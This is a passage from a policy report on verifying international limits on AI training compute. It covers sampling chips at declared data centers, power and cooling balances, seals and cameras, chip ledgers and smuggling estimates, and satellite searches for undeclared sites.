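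The lowest threshold also produces the most innocent omissions. If 2% of owners forget to file or misunderstand the rule, about 200 sites will be missing from the list at a threshold of 16, and about one at 10,000. This rate is not pessimistic, since 5% of the Texas projects had not answered after four months, although National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) had warned developers that they would lose their connection if they did not comply. A verifier would have to investigate each missing site it found. A shorter form for small clusters and a penalty-free period for correcting mistakes would reduce these omissions, but a dishonest owner who was caught could also use that period to escape a penalty.

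As algorithms improve, any threshold will have to fall to keep covering the same capabilities, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a threshold of 10,000 chips would have to fall to about 1,100 after two years and to 16 after just under six. Their draft restricts research on better algorithms to slow this trend. It also lets the head of the technical body lower the cluster threshold immediately in an urgent case. That change lapses after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it.

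## Checking a declared data center on site

The declaration for Northfield, an invented site, lists 80,000 H100s and 20,000 B200s in two halls. A routine inspection, held under standing rules and without any need for suspicion, would check whether this is true. No treaty yet sets a procedure for inspecting AI data centers, but the published proposals agree on the main steps. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors count the chips and confirm that a random sample of the expected ones is present. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also propose that inspectors compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, confirm the chip models and look for signs of tampering.

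On-site checks require no new technology. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report says that states could begin such visits almost immediately if they admit inspectors. Inspectors can count the chips without seeing any code, though determining what the chips compute is a separate question.

### From arrival to departure

Inspectors would give little notice, because an operator with a week's warning could fill empty racks with chips borrowed from another site. Under ordinary safeguards agreements, the IAEA had to give 24 hours' notice of an inspection. Baker notes that the Additional Protocol cut this to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. An operator could not move and install thousands of chips in two hours.

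On arrival, the inspectors compare the building with its declared plans. They measure rooms, follow the main power cables and cooling pipes, and ask to see what is behind each locked door. They then count the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. If Northfield keeps its chips in eight-chip servers, four to a rack, it has 12,500 servers in 3,125 racks, and a small team can count them all in a day. A large rack leaves an obvious gap when it is missing. Some newer Nvidia racks hold 72 chips and can weigh about 3,300 pounds, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*.

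Individual chips are harder to count because they sit inside closed servers, so inspectors check a random sample from the declared list. They choose the sample after they arrive so that the operator cannot prepare those servers. If the declaration gives each chip's position along with its serial number, the inspectors can go to the right server and read the number from the hardware.

A serial number can help inspectors trace hardware back through the supply chain. According to Engadget, Bloomberg investigated a rack of restricted Nvidia chips that a Shanghai company had listed as collateral for a bank loan. Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number into a public warranty database and traced it to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Gigabyte would not say who had bought the rack. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that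 Gigabyte later said the Nvidia servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia. The serial number was enough to identify the manufacturer, but identifying the buyer required the manufacturer's sales records. A serial number on paper also doesn't prove that the machine is in the building, so inspectors can't accept a printed inventory in place of seeing the hardware.

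The inspector next confirms that a chip matches its label. A dead or cheaper chip could carry the right number while the real one is used elsewhere. Each H100 holds a private cryptographic key, a secret number that lets it sign messages so that others can verify the signature. An inspector can send the chip a fresh random message and check the signature it returns. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from a capable state that possesses the chips, and anyone who extracted a key could make another device answer in the chip's place. The inspector can therefore also disconnect the server from the network and give it a calculation with a known answer. A chip that is too slow or has too little memory will not finish in the expected time.

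The inspectors then compare the electricity and cooling meter readings with the load the declared chips should produce. Before leaving, they attach seals and check the cameras that will record what happens until the next visit.

### How many chips to check

Suppose an operator has declared N chips, of which M are missing or false, and inspectors check n at random. Each bad chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is therefore about

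P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᴹ.

This gives nearly the same results as the earlier formula for nuclear containers, but it stays accurate when the inspectors check a large share of the items. For a 95% chance of detection, the required sample is

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/M)),

or roughly 3N/M when M is large. At a site with 100,000 declared chips, inspectors need about 299 checks if 1,000 chips are missing or false, and about 2,950 if 100 are. With only 10 bad chips they would need almost 26,000, or about a quarter of all the chips at the site.

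The right sample size depends on how many missing chips would matter. By the earlier training-time formula, 1,000 H100s would take more than three years to do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so 299 checks are enough for an agreement that covers only the largest models. The MIRI draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 100 H100s could reach in about four months. An inspector enforcing that limit would need the larger sample and would still have a 5% chance of missing the violation.

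For a given number of missing chips, the chance of detection depends on the share of chips that inspectors check. The hypothetical country described earlier has 40 large sites with 50,000 chips each, or 2 million in all. If inspectors check 150 chips at every site, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 missing chips, whether the chips came from one site or from all 40. If inspectors visit only 10 sites, chosen at random, and all the missing chips came from one site, there is a 75% chance that they won't visit that site.

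Chips also tend to go missing in groups, because removing a server is easier than taking one chip out of it. Suppose Northfield has removed 125 servers, which held 1,000 chips. Inspectors who pick servers at random need to examine about 296 of the 12,500 positions for a 95% chance of finding a missing server. Reading all eight chips at each position hardly helps, because checking for one is enough to tell that the server is gone. If the operator had instead replaced one chip in each of 1,000 servers, reading all eight would help a great deal, and inspectors would need to examine only about 37 servers.

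These figures assume that the inspector always recognizes a false chip. If the identity test detects only half of false chips, the site with 1,000 of them requires about 598 checks instead of 299. Missing chips are easier to recognize because an empty slot needs no identity test.

Some discrepancies may be honest mistakes. If 0.5% of Northfield's entries are wrong because of typing errors or recent repairs, a sample of 299 has a 78% chance of including at least one. An inspector who treated every discrepancy as a violation would accuse most honest operators. The operator needs a short period to produce the chip or its repair record, and the inspectors can enlarge the sample if too many entries remain unexplained.

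As with the nuclear samples, inspectors who draw a sample from the list check only what is on the list. If the same hall also holds 10,000 undeclared chips, the inspectors could read the serial numbers of all 100,000 declared chips and find nothing wrong.

### Finding extra chips at a declared site

The simplest remedy is to draw another sample from the building itself. Inspectors pick random rack positions, read the chips there and look them up in the declaration. If 10,000 of 110,000 chips are undeclared, about 32 such checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the declaration gives each chip's position, inspectors can also catch an undeclared chip with a copied serial number, because it would be in the wrong place. The method works only where inspectors can go, so they first need to know that they have seen every room.

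In design information verification, the IAEA compares a nuclear facility with its declared design. Baker and colleagues suggest using this method at AI data centers to rule out hidden rooms. Inspectors can best do this before the builders close the walls and floors, when they can see where each cable and pipe goes. At an existing data center, they have to rely on measurements, such as comparing the building's outside dimensions with the combined dimensions of its rooms.

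A room for 10,000 H100s would be hard to overlook in such a comparison. At four servers to a rack, the chips would fill about 313 racks. These would need more than 900 square meters, at three square meters per rack including aisles, and cables for about 11 megawatts. But a room for 100 chips could be as small as an office. The operator could also rebuild after the check, so inspectors would have to repeat it whenever the site changed.

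During a full walk-through, inspectors enter every room, including storerooms, offices, plant rooms and the halls of other tenants. If a tenant refuses to open a hall, the inspectors can't rule out extra chips there. They may still learn enough through managed access, which lets them answer an agreed question without seeing unrelated secrets.

### The power balance

Power accounting, as Scher and Thiergart call it, compares a site's actual electrical load with the load its declared chips should draw, so it doesn't depend on seeing the chips. Northfield's declared chips, other equipment and cooling together draw 146 megawatts at rated power. Each H100 needs about 1.34 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment and cooling, so another 10,000 would add 13.4 megawatts, or about 9%.

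Whether inspectors would notice the extra load depends on how accurate the comparison is. Suppose they want a 95% chance of detecting it and will accept false alarms at 5% of honest sites. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the extra load must be at least 3.3 times the standard error. Detecting 10,000 extra H100s therefore requires a standard error of at most 4.1 megawatts, or 2.8% of the declared load. The table compares this required accuracy with the number of checks needed to find the same number of missing chips.

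| Number of H100s | Checks for a 95% chance of finding them if they are missing | Extra load if they are undeclared and running | Largest standard error that would still expose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 13.4 megawatts | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 299 | 1.3 megawatts | 0.28% |
| 100 | 2,950 | 0.13 megawatts | 0.028% |

A meter accurate to 1% can reveal 10,000 extra chips, but not 1,000. The expected load is more uncertain than the meter reading, because chips don't always draw their rated power. If 110,000 chips ran at 92% of rated power, the site would draw about the same 146 megawatts as the declared 100,000 at full power. Scher and Thiergart add that power accounting is difficult at sites that mix older and newer chips, as Northfield does, or AI chips and other computers.

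Inspectors can measure the chips' load at the racks instead of estimating it. They place meters on the racks and on the cooling and electrical equipment, add up the readings, and subtract the total from the electricity entering the site. Suppose 159 megawatts enter Northfield while the rack meters show 122 and the other equipment accounts for 26. The remaining 11 megawatts must be going to something without a meter. If each of the three totals has a standard error of 1%, the difference has a standard error of about 2 megawatts, so a gap of 11 is very unlikely to be a measurement error. On the same assumptions, the smallest unmetered group inspectors could reliably detect is about 5,600 H100s.

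This balance does not depend on how hard the declared chips are working, but it requires installing meters. Baker and colleagues considered sensors on chips and racks for the more demanding task of estimating how much computing the chips have done. That might take one sensor per chip, or millions of devices worldwide. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. To look for unexplained loads at Northfield, inspectors could start by metering its 3,125 racks, or the smaller number of cables that supply whole rows.

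Chips that are switched off draw no power, so inspectors need meter records from the months between visits as well as a reading on the day. They also need to know about every supply line and generator, since power that bypasses the meters won't appear in the balance. Cooling offers a partly independent check because almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. In a water-cooled hall, the heat removed in kilowatts is about 4.2 times the water flow in liters per second times the rise in the water's temperature in degrees Celsius. With a rise of 10 degrees, Northfield's declared computing equipment needs about 2,900 liters per second. Unless they had their own cooling, the 10,000 extra chips would need another 270 liters per second, even if they ran on an undeclared generator.

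The power balance will become a weaker check as chips become more efficient. The same 13.4 megawatts that supply 10,000 H100s would supply 7,000 B200s, which have the computing power of about 16,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After three years at that rate, an unexplained megawatt could supply about four times as much computing power. Inspectors would have to reduce the measurement error to match, or rely more on searching the building.

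Baker and colleagues treat design checks as a supplement because these checks cover too little, or are too easy to get around, to verify compliance alone. Combining them with other checks makes inspection of a known address considerably stronger. To hide a large cluster there, an operator would need a room that the design check missed, power that the meters didn't record, and staff who kept quiet. An operator who expects these checks has good reason to put the extra chips at an address the inspectors don't know about.

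### Seals and cameras between visits

An inspection shows what was at the site on one day. By the earlier formula, 10,000 H100s need 12 days for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors make four unannounced visits a year at random times, they have about a 12% chance of visiting while the chips are away for 12 days. With a visit every week on average, the chance is 82%. Moving the chips and installing them elsewhere would make the absence longer, but inspectors making four visits a year would still miss a 60-day absence about half the time.

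Scher and Thiergart suggest continuous monitoring if routine visits are too infrequent to detect chips being moved. Security cameras are already standard in data centers, but inspectors would have little reason to trust the operator's recordings and would probably install their own cameras. Baker and colleagues point to the IAEA's cameras as a model. These are designed to reveal tampering, and inspectors check them on site. In a data center, the cameras would need to cover the servers and the routes equipment takes in and out, but not the staff's screens.

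Seals are cheaper but don't suit equipment that technicians open often. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA's seals each have a unique identifier, so nobody can simply replace a broken one. Northfield's declaration lists 300 failed chips in storage. If they all failed within the 90-day reporting period, technicians opened a server more than three times a day on average, and seals on every rack would soon be useless. Seals work better on the storeroom with the failed chips, on empty halls, and on unused power connections.

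Another method is to send all equipment through a few monitored gates. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to continuous monitoring of certain facilities under START I. Scher and Thiergart think the fences and cameras most data centers already have would probably be enough for this if both sides could monitor them. Inspectors at the gates would compare each delivery or removal with the operator's notice of transfer.

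Even an accidental camera failure or broken seal leaves a gap in monitoring. Inspectors can restore some confidence by repeating the sample and the walk-through, but these checks cannot show what happened during the gap. A site with frequent failures therefore needs more visits or permanent inspection staff.

The MIRI draft would have states accept continuous on-site verification at registered clusters. Scher and colleagues argue that permanent government oversight of private businesses has precedent, citing American meat producers, who may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. But those inspectors work for the producers' own government. A state may find it much harder to accept a rival's inspectors in its most valuable data centers.

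### What inspections cost

A small team can inspect a large site by sampling its chips. If locating, reading and testing a chip takes five minutes, 299 checks take 25 hours of work, or about half a day for a team of six. The same team would need about a week for the larger sample of 2,950. Checking all 100,000 chips would take one person more than four years.

Suppose a visit to a large site takes six people three days, including the walk-through and meter checks. Visiting each of the hypothetical country's 40 large sites four times a year would take 2,880 person-days, or about 13 full-time inspectors. Sending two people to each of its 10,000 smallest sites for one day a year would take 20,000 person-days, or about 90 inspectors, not counting travel. This is another reason to move small clusters into larger facilities, as the MIRI draft proposes.

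Inspecting 40 sites four times a year would take 160 inspections, while the New START treaty provided for 18 a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. IAEA safeguards are a closer comparison because they also cover a civilian industry. In 2023, Baker roughly calculated that the direct cost of inspections under rules on large-scale AI development in data centers, including interruptions, would be below or close to what states have accepted for nuclear safeguards. The AI industry has grown considerably since then.

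Downtime is small if inspectors plan the visit well. Taking 299 eight-chip servers offline for an hour each loses about 2,400 chip-hours, or 0.1% of what Northfield can provide in a day. But a training run may use thousands of chips at once, and removing one server can interrupt the whole run. The operator could save the run's progress beforehand or move the work to spare servers. This requires some notice, but the inspectors can withhold the list of servers until the operator is ready. Shutting down the whole site for an hour to test the power balance would lose about 40 times as many chip-hours as opening the sampled servers, so rack meters are probably a better option.

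Companies will also worry about trade secrets. Inspectors who count chips don't need model weights, training data or code, but they will see how the company arranges its servers, network and cooling. Detailed power records can reveal more, since researchers have used power consumption to distinguish kinds of computing work. Hourly averages are enough for the power balance and disclose less than readings taken every second. Baker expects some companies to object to having inspectors or their equipment near sensitive information, but he points out that states accepted this risk in nuclear arms control.

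### Keeping AI chips apart from other computers and from military sites

Scher and Thiergart recommend that AI data centers contain no other kinds of computing. A power reading for the whole site is of little use if other computers that use a lot of power share the supply. Separation would also help in an emergency, because the authorities could shut down the AI chips without cutting off a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

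They also advise against putting AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities. An inspector who has to cross a military base to count chips may see things that have nothing to do with AI, which gives the host state a legitimate reason to refuse the visit. A dishonest state could use the same reason as an excuse. Refusing access would be harder to justify if the sites were separate.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that separation would take one to two years. It is easiest in new buildings. Moving an existing AI cluster out of a shared data center is expensive, and a company may want its AI chips close to the computers that store its data. A separate hall with its own entrance, power supply and cooling would provide much of the benefit at a lower cost, although inspectors would still have to rule out hidden connections to the rest of the building.

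Military users may rent chips in a commercial data center, so separate buildings don't fully solve the problem they pose. Inspectors can still read serial numbers and meters there, but the host state may want to keep them away from particular servers. If the state withholds 2,000 of Northfield's chips from the sample, the inspectors can vouch for at most 98,000. The state could let the inspectors check those servers before the military user moves in and then seal them, or it could limit how many chips any site may exclude.

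### Trials so far

No government or international body appears to have published an account of a trial inspection of a declared AI data center, though a confidential trial may have taken place. Baker and colleagues list pilot programs among the remaining work and mention voluntary arrangements with companies as one way to start.

The closest known case is an export investigation. The US Commerce Department suspected that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was diverting restricted chips. It requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and carried out an on-site check with Singaporean authorities the following month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. During the check, agents interviewed a company executive. The case shows that two governments can cooperate on such a visit, but the inspectors were investigating a suspected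 company, not checking a state's voluntary declaration.

Nvidia also inspects customers' facilities to confirm that its chips are at authorized locations. In late November 2026 it announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can check the location, authenticity and condition of chips. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the software was running on more than 100,000 chips. But the software does not send its data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in its customers' good standing. A verifier could therefore use Nvidia's findings as leads but would still need to inspect the sites.

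A trial at one cooperative data center could replace several of the assumptions here with measurements. It would show how long a check takes and how many entries are wrong at an honest site. If the organizers also placed some undeclared chips in the building without telling the inspectors, they could measure how often the inspectors found the chips.

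## Comparing declared chips with the chips that were made

Searching every room at Northfield would not reveal chips at an undeclared site. A verifier could detect that such chips exist by subtracting the number of chips that states have declared from the number that factories have made. This would show how many chips are missing, but not where they are.

The verifier could also use the count to judge how far to rely on other checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring chip use is only as effective as its coverage of the total stock, and leaves the question of coverage to other work. Coverage matters most for rules about running existing models, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

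### Why count chips before looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend that verifiers focus on tracking chips, partly because a state could probably hide the buildings. A violator could use distributed training to split 100,000 chips among 20 sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes use. According to an estimate they cite, about 500 data centers worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt site would not stand out.

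They also argue that chips are closer than data centers to what an agreement would restrict. In 2024, data centers used more than 80% of their electricity for work other than AI, so inspectors with a list of all large data centers would visit many buildings that contained no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. This argument has probably weakened since then. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024.

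Their remaining argument is that few factories can make these chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that AI chip production depends on. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three of its plants support the process used to make most AI chips. Other steps are just as concentrated. As Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips.

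Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data center construction. They think this may be enough by itself when a government regulates its own companies, which are less able to hide a site than a state is. They expect chip tracking to be the more reliable method between rival states.

### The chip account

A chip account is a balance for one country over a set period:

unexplained = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retired − declared.

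The opening stock is the number of chips in the country when the account begins, and the declared figure is the number the country lists at the end. In a worldwide account, imports and exports cancel out.

Nuclear inspectors calculate a similar balance from operators' accounts and call the difference between the expected and measured amounts "material unaccounted for". At plants that process powders and liquids, the difference is rarely zero because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors therefore check whether it is larger than these causes can explain. At a reactor that handles only sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero because inspectors can count the assemblies.

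*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction with nuclear material accountancy. Unlike a nuclear material balance, a chip registry that starts at the factory also includes chips that nobody has declared. Its errors come mainly from missing records.

A country that follows the rules can still have an unexplained remainder. In the hypothetical country with a threshold of 750 chips, 400,000 chips were in clusters too small to declare, and all of them would appear in the remainder. The verifier would have to estimate the number of such chips and subtract it, and would also have to account for chips in transit and in warehouses.

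Counting each chip model separately also makes the account more accurate. If 100,000 chips of unknown model are missing, the missing capacity could be 100,000 H100e if they are H100s or 230,000 H100e if they are B200s.

### The error in each term

The opening stock is the least reliable term, because companies sold those chips before anyone kept a common ledger. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, probably measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some known but small and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

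They treat that million as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if every known owner can show where its chips are, since a company could put chips it bought openly into an undeclared building.

The number of chips produced should be the easiest figure to get right, because manufacturers know how many they have made. But outsiders don't have their records. Epoch AI estimates sales mainly from companies' revenue and reported average prices, then uses analysts' figures to divide the chips among buyers. The analysts' figures can change quickly. In August 2024, Bloomberg analysts estimated that Alphabet accounted for 7% of Nvidia's revenue and Amazon for 6%. By January 2025, their estimates were 5.6% for Alphabet and 7.5% for Amazon. A verifier with access to factory records could avoid relying on these estimates but would have to check that the records,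 including the count of chips that failed testing, had not been falsified.

Imports and exports are harder to follow because chips often pass through server makers and distributors before they reach a data center. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials investigated in 2025, is a small real example of comparing imports with the chips found at a company's sites. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) quotes reporting that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. This does not prove diversion, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have gone to China.

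A dishonest owner can hide working chips by reporting them as retired. The number of retired chips will also become large, since AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years. If a country with 10 million chips reports retiring a fifth of them each year, and 5% of those reports are false, 100,000 working chips go uncounted annually.

Inspectors can directly check only the declared term, by sampling chips at the listed sites. These checks are essential because a state can also close a gap by declaring chips that don't exist. If it hides 10,000 chips in one province and falsely lists 10,000 more at a known data center, the account still balances.

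### A worked example

Suppose a verifier draws up an account for an invented country that makes its own AI chips. The standard errors are also invented and, for simplicity, independent.

| Term | Million H100e | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 4.0 | 0.28 |
| Production | 7.0 | 0.07 |
| Imports minus exports | −0.5 | 0.06 |
| Retired | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total supply | 10.0 | 0.30 |
| Declared | 9.8 | Close to 0 |
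| Unexplained | 0.2 | 0.30 |

The verifier combines the errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root, which gives 0.3 million, or 3% of the supply. The gap of 0.2 million is smaller than this combined error. If the country had hidden nothing, errors would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

The same figures are compatible with a large hidden stock. If the country had hidden 0.5 million H100e, the expected gap would be 1.7 standard errors. A verifier who flagged only gaps of at least two standard errors would miss that stock about 63% of the time. By the standard used earlier for the power balance, a verifier could use the account to reliably detect only stocks of at least 3.3 standard errors, or about 1 million H100e.

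The account is more useful for setting an upper limit. With a gap of 0.2 million chips, the verifier can be about 95% confident that the hidden stock is below 0.7 million. That would reassure someone who feared a secret program of 2 million chips, but it is far too imprecise to enforce a rule about clusters of 10,000. To detect 10,000 missing chips reliably, the verifier would need a standard error of about 3,000, or 0.03% of the supply.

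Almost nine-tenths of the variance comes from error in the opening stock. Perfect records of production, trade and retirement would reduce the total error only from 0.30 to 0.28 million, while halving the error in the opening stock would reduce it to about 0.18 million. Spending on old sales records would therefore improve this account more than spending on tracking new production.

The verifier can avoid the opening-stock error by measuring only the change in the gap over the period. A mistake in the opening stock affects the gap equally at the start and the end, so it cancels out. The standard error of the change is only about 0.10 million chips, so the verifier could reliably detect about 350,000 chips diverted during the period, but not chips hidden before it began.

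### How large a real gap can be

The best-studied gap in the records concerns chips smuggled into China in violation of US export controls. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

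Epoch AI made two estimates of the same quantity and combined them. For the diversion estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports alleged had left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. It lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It repeated the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation), and the median result was about 530,000 H100e.

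The resale estimate starts from the market inside China. Following an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024, it assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers and that most of them sold between 204 and 12,000 chips each. It added an allowance for buyers who had bypassed these sellers. The median resale estimate was about 700,000 H100e. The final estimate averages the resale and diversion estimates, with more weight on diversion because some diversion cases include specific quantities.

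The diversion estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected, which is unknown. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 10% would imply a total of 1 million, and a rate of 80% would imply 125,000.

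Nearly 90% of the alleged total comes from two cases, Megaspeed and an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e, well within Epoch AI's range, but both estimates draw on the CNAS study, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

For a chip account, the width of the range matters more than the median. The range is 1.3 million H100e wide, enough for 130 clusters of 10,000 chips. An outside verifier drawing up an account for China would have to include this uncertainty in the import term.

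China could declare all the chips smuggled into the country, in which case an account based on official trade records would show more chips declared than supplied. Such a surplus could conceal a hidden stock. If 660,000 chips had entered China without a record and the state hid the same number, the declared total would match the recorded supply. A verifier therefore needs to investigate surpluses as well as shortages, and owners need some assurance that they can declare smuggled chips without being punished for how they got them.

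### Following each chip by serial number

If a ledger had an entry for every chip, a verifier could list the missing chips instead of estimating their number. Suppose factories have made 7 million chips since the ledger began, and 6.98 million of their serial numbers appear in declarations or destruction records. The ledger would show the last known holder of each of the other 20,000 chips. The verifier might find that 12,000 were last in a distributor's warehouse, 5,000 were on their way to a customer, and 3,000 belonged to a company that has since closed. An investigator could immediately question the distributor and the carrier, and look for the owners of the closed company.

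The ledger would also contain errors. If 0.5% of the serial numbers in the declarations were mistyped, about 35,000 chips would seem to be missing. Most of these errors would be easy to recognize, because a mistyped number leaves both a factory number without a declaration and a declared number without a factory record, while a missing chip leaves only the unmatched factory number.

The ledger also has to track chips to the building where they end up. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. A ledger that ended with the first sale would have shown a legitimate buyer for every server. But according to the indictment, the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use that many. A verifier could have noticed this by comparing the company's purchases with its declared data centers.

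### Monitoring factories and deliveries

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes three sets of records. Suppliers would report the movement of critical chipmaking equipment and components, chipmakers would report their output and sales to a global registry, and owners would report where finished chips go and what they are for. The component records would help check the chipmakers' reports. Suppose a chip needs eight stacks of memory, and memory makers have delivered 8.4 million stacks to a plant that reports making 1 million chips. The plant must then account for the remaining 400,000 stacks, enough for another 50,000 chips.

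Scher and colleagues propose monitoring memory and logic chips from manufacture through testing, packaging and assembly, until the finished chips are in a declared data center. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Sales to other members of the agreement would normally be approved, but sales to non-members would not. Even among members, the rules would be stricter for chipmaking machines than for chips, because a state could import the machines, leave the agreement and go on making chips for years.

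The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for factory inspections. For thirteen years, it allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories around the clock, weigh departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes x-ray them. Chips are far smaller than missiles, and inspectors can't tell what they do from the outside of a box. As well as gate inspections, inspectors would therefore need access to the packaging and testing lines, where AI chips are recognizable by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory.

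Many proposals do not include such access. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six include some form of production tracking, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Without inspections, the production term depends on what manufacturers and their governments choose to report.

Deliveries are another weak point. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) reviews checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. On-site inspections work but take a lot of labor, and video tours are cheaper but easier to fake. Software can estimate a chip's location from its response times, but it reveals little during shipping and storage, when the chip is not yet running. A verifier would have to track chips through those stages with sealed shipments, warehouse counts and matching reports from sender and receiver.

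Avellar also finds that BIS has too little money and outdated technology for the checks it already carries out. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which she thinks would not be enough. Accredited private auditors could do much of the work instead, but no accreditation system exists yet.

### Chips that the ledger would miss

Factories outside the system would leave the largest gap. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed. A ledger that covered only TSMC and its customers would miss this production. The MIRI draft would bring Chinese factories under monitoring, since China would help lead the coalition. But other states would then need to confirm that inspectors in China saw every production line, and China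 would want the same assurance about factories elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze this problem of mutual verification.

They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. If a dangerous model someday required far fewer or simpler chips, a smaller factory might be enough. They expect that factory would still be easier to find than the data centers a verifier would need to look for by then.

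False claims that chips were scrapped are easier to prevent, since the MIRI draft requires certified destruction. Owners also could not sell or reuse parts without permission, since working parts could go into chips that nobody tracks. Governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to give owners a reason to hand them in. An owner might still claim that a chip was lost or stolen, so the ledger should count those chips as unexplained until someone finds them.

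Chips sold before the agreement are the hardest to account for. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, and distributors. They rate these records as very useful to domestic authorities for locating clusters of 1,000 H100e or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. The records would also help with secret government projects, because even a classified program has probably bought chips through ordinary suppliers at some point. The records help much less with smuggled chips, for which the draft relies on police investigations and monitoring of the black market, including repair shops.

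A hidden stock of old chips would shrink as they failed, if the state could not secretly replace them. But better algorithms could more than make up for the losses. If the invented country had hidden 500,000 chips and lost 20% of them each year, it would have 320,000 after two years. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a factor of three each year, those chips could do the same work as about 2.9 million could at the start.

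## Searching for undeclared data centers from outside

Even if a chip account shows that 300,000 chips are missing, inspectors still have to locate them. A verifier can search without the host state's help by studying satellite images, power and permit records, and the sales of companies that supply data centers. Wasil and colleagues class methods that need little or no access as national technical means, the arms-control term for a state's own tools for watching others. They say that verification in general should be very likely to detect a violation and should give warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

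### What satellite images show

From above, a large AI data center looks much like a warehouse, except for the equipment around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its public database of AI data centers, lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories. Cooling units with fans on top sit beside the building or on its roof, because the chips give off so much heat. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026).

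Any of these features can be missing or misleading. A substation beside a data center may serve its neighbors, and in China and the United Arab Emirates substations are often indoors. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too. Amazon's standard data center building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

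Data centers without AI chips also have cooling units, generators and substations, so analysts have to judge whether there is enough cooling for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a campus in Inner Mongolia, concluded that two of the campus's three zones had cooling suited to AI and the third did not. Searching all of China this way would be a large job, since the country had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023, according to Hanso's *More than Meets the AI* (2025).

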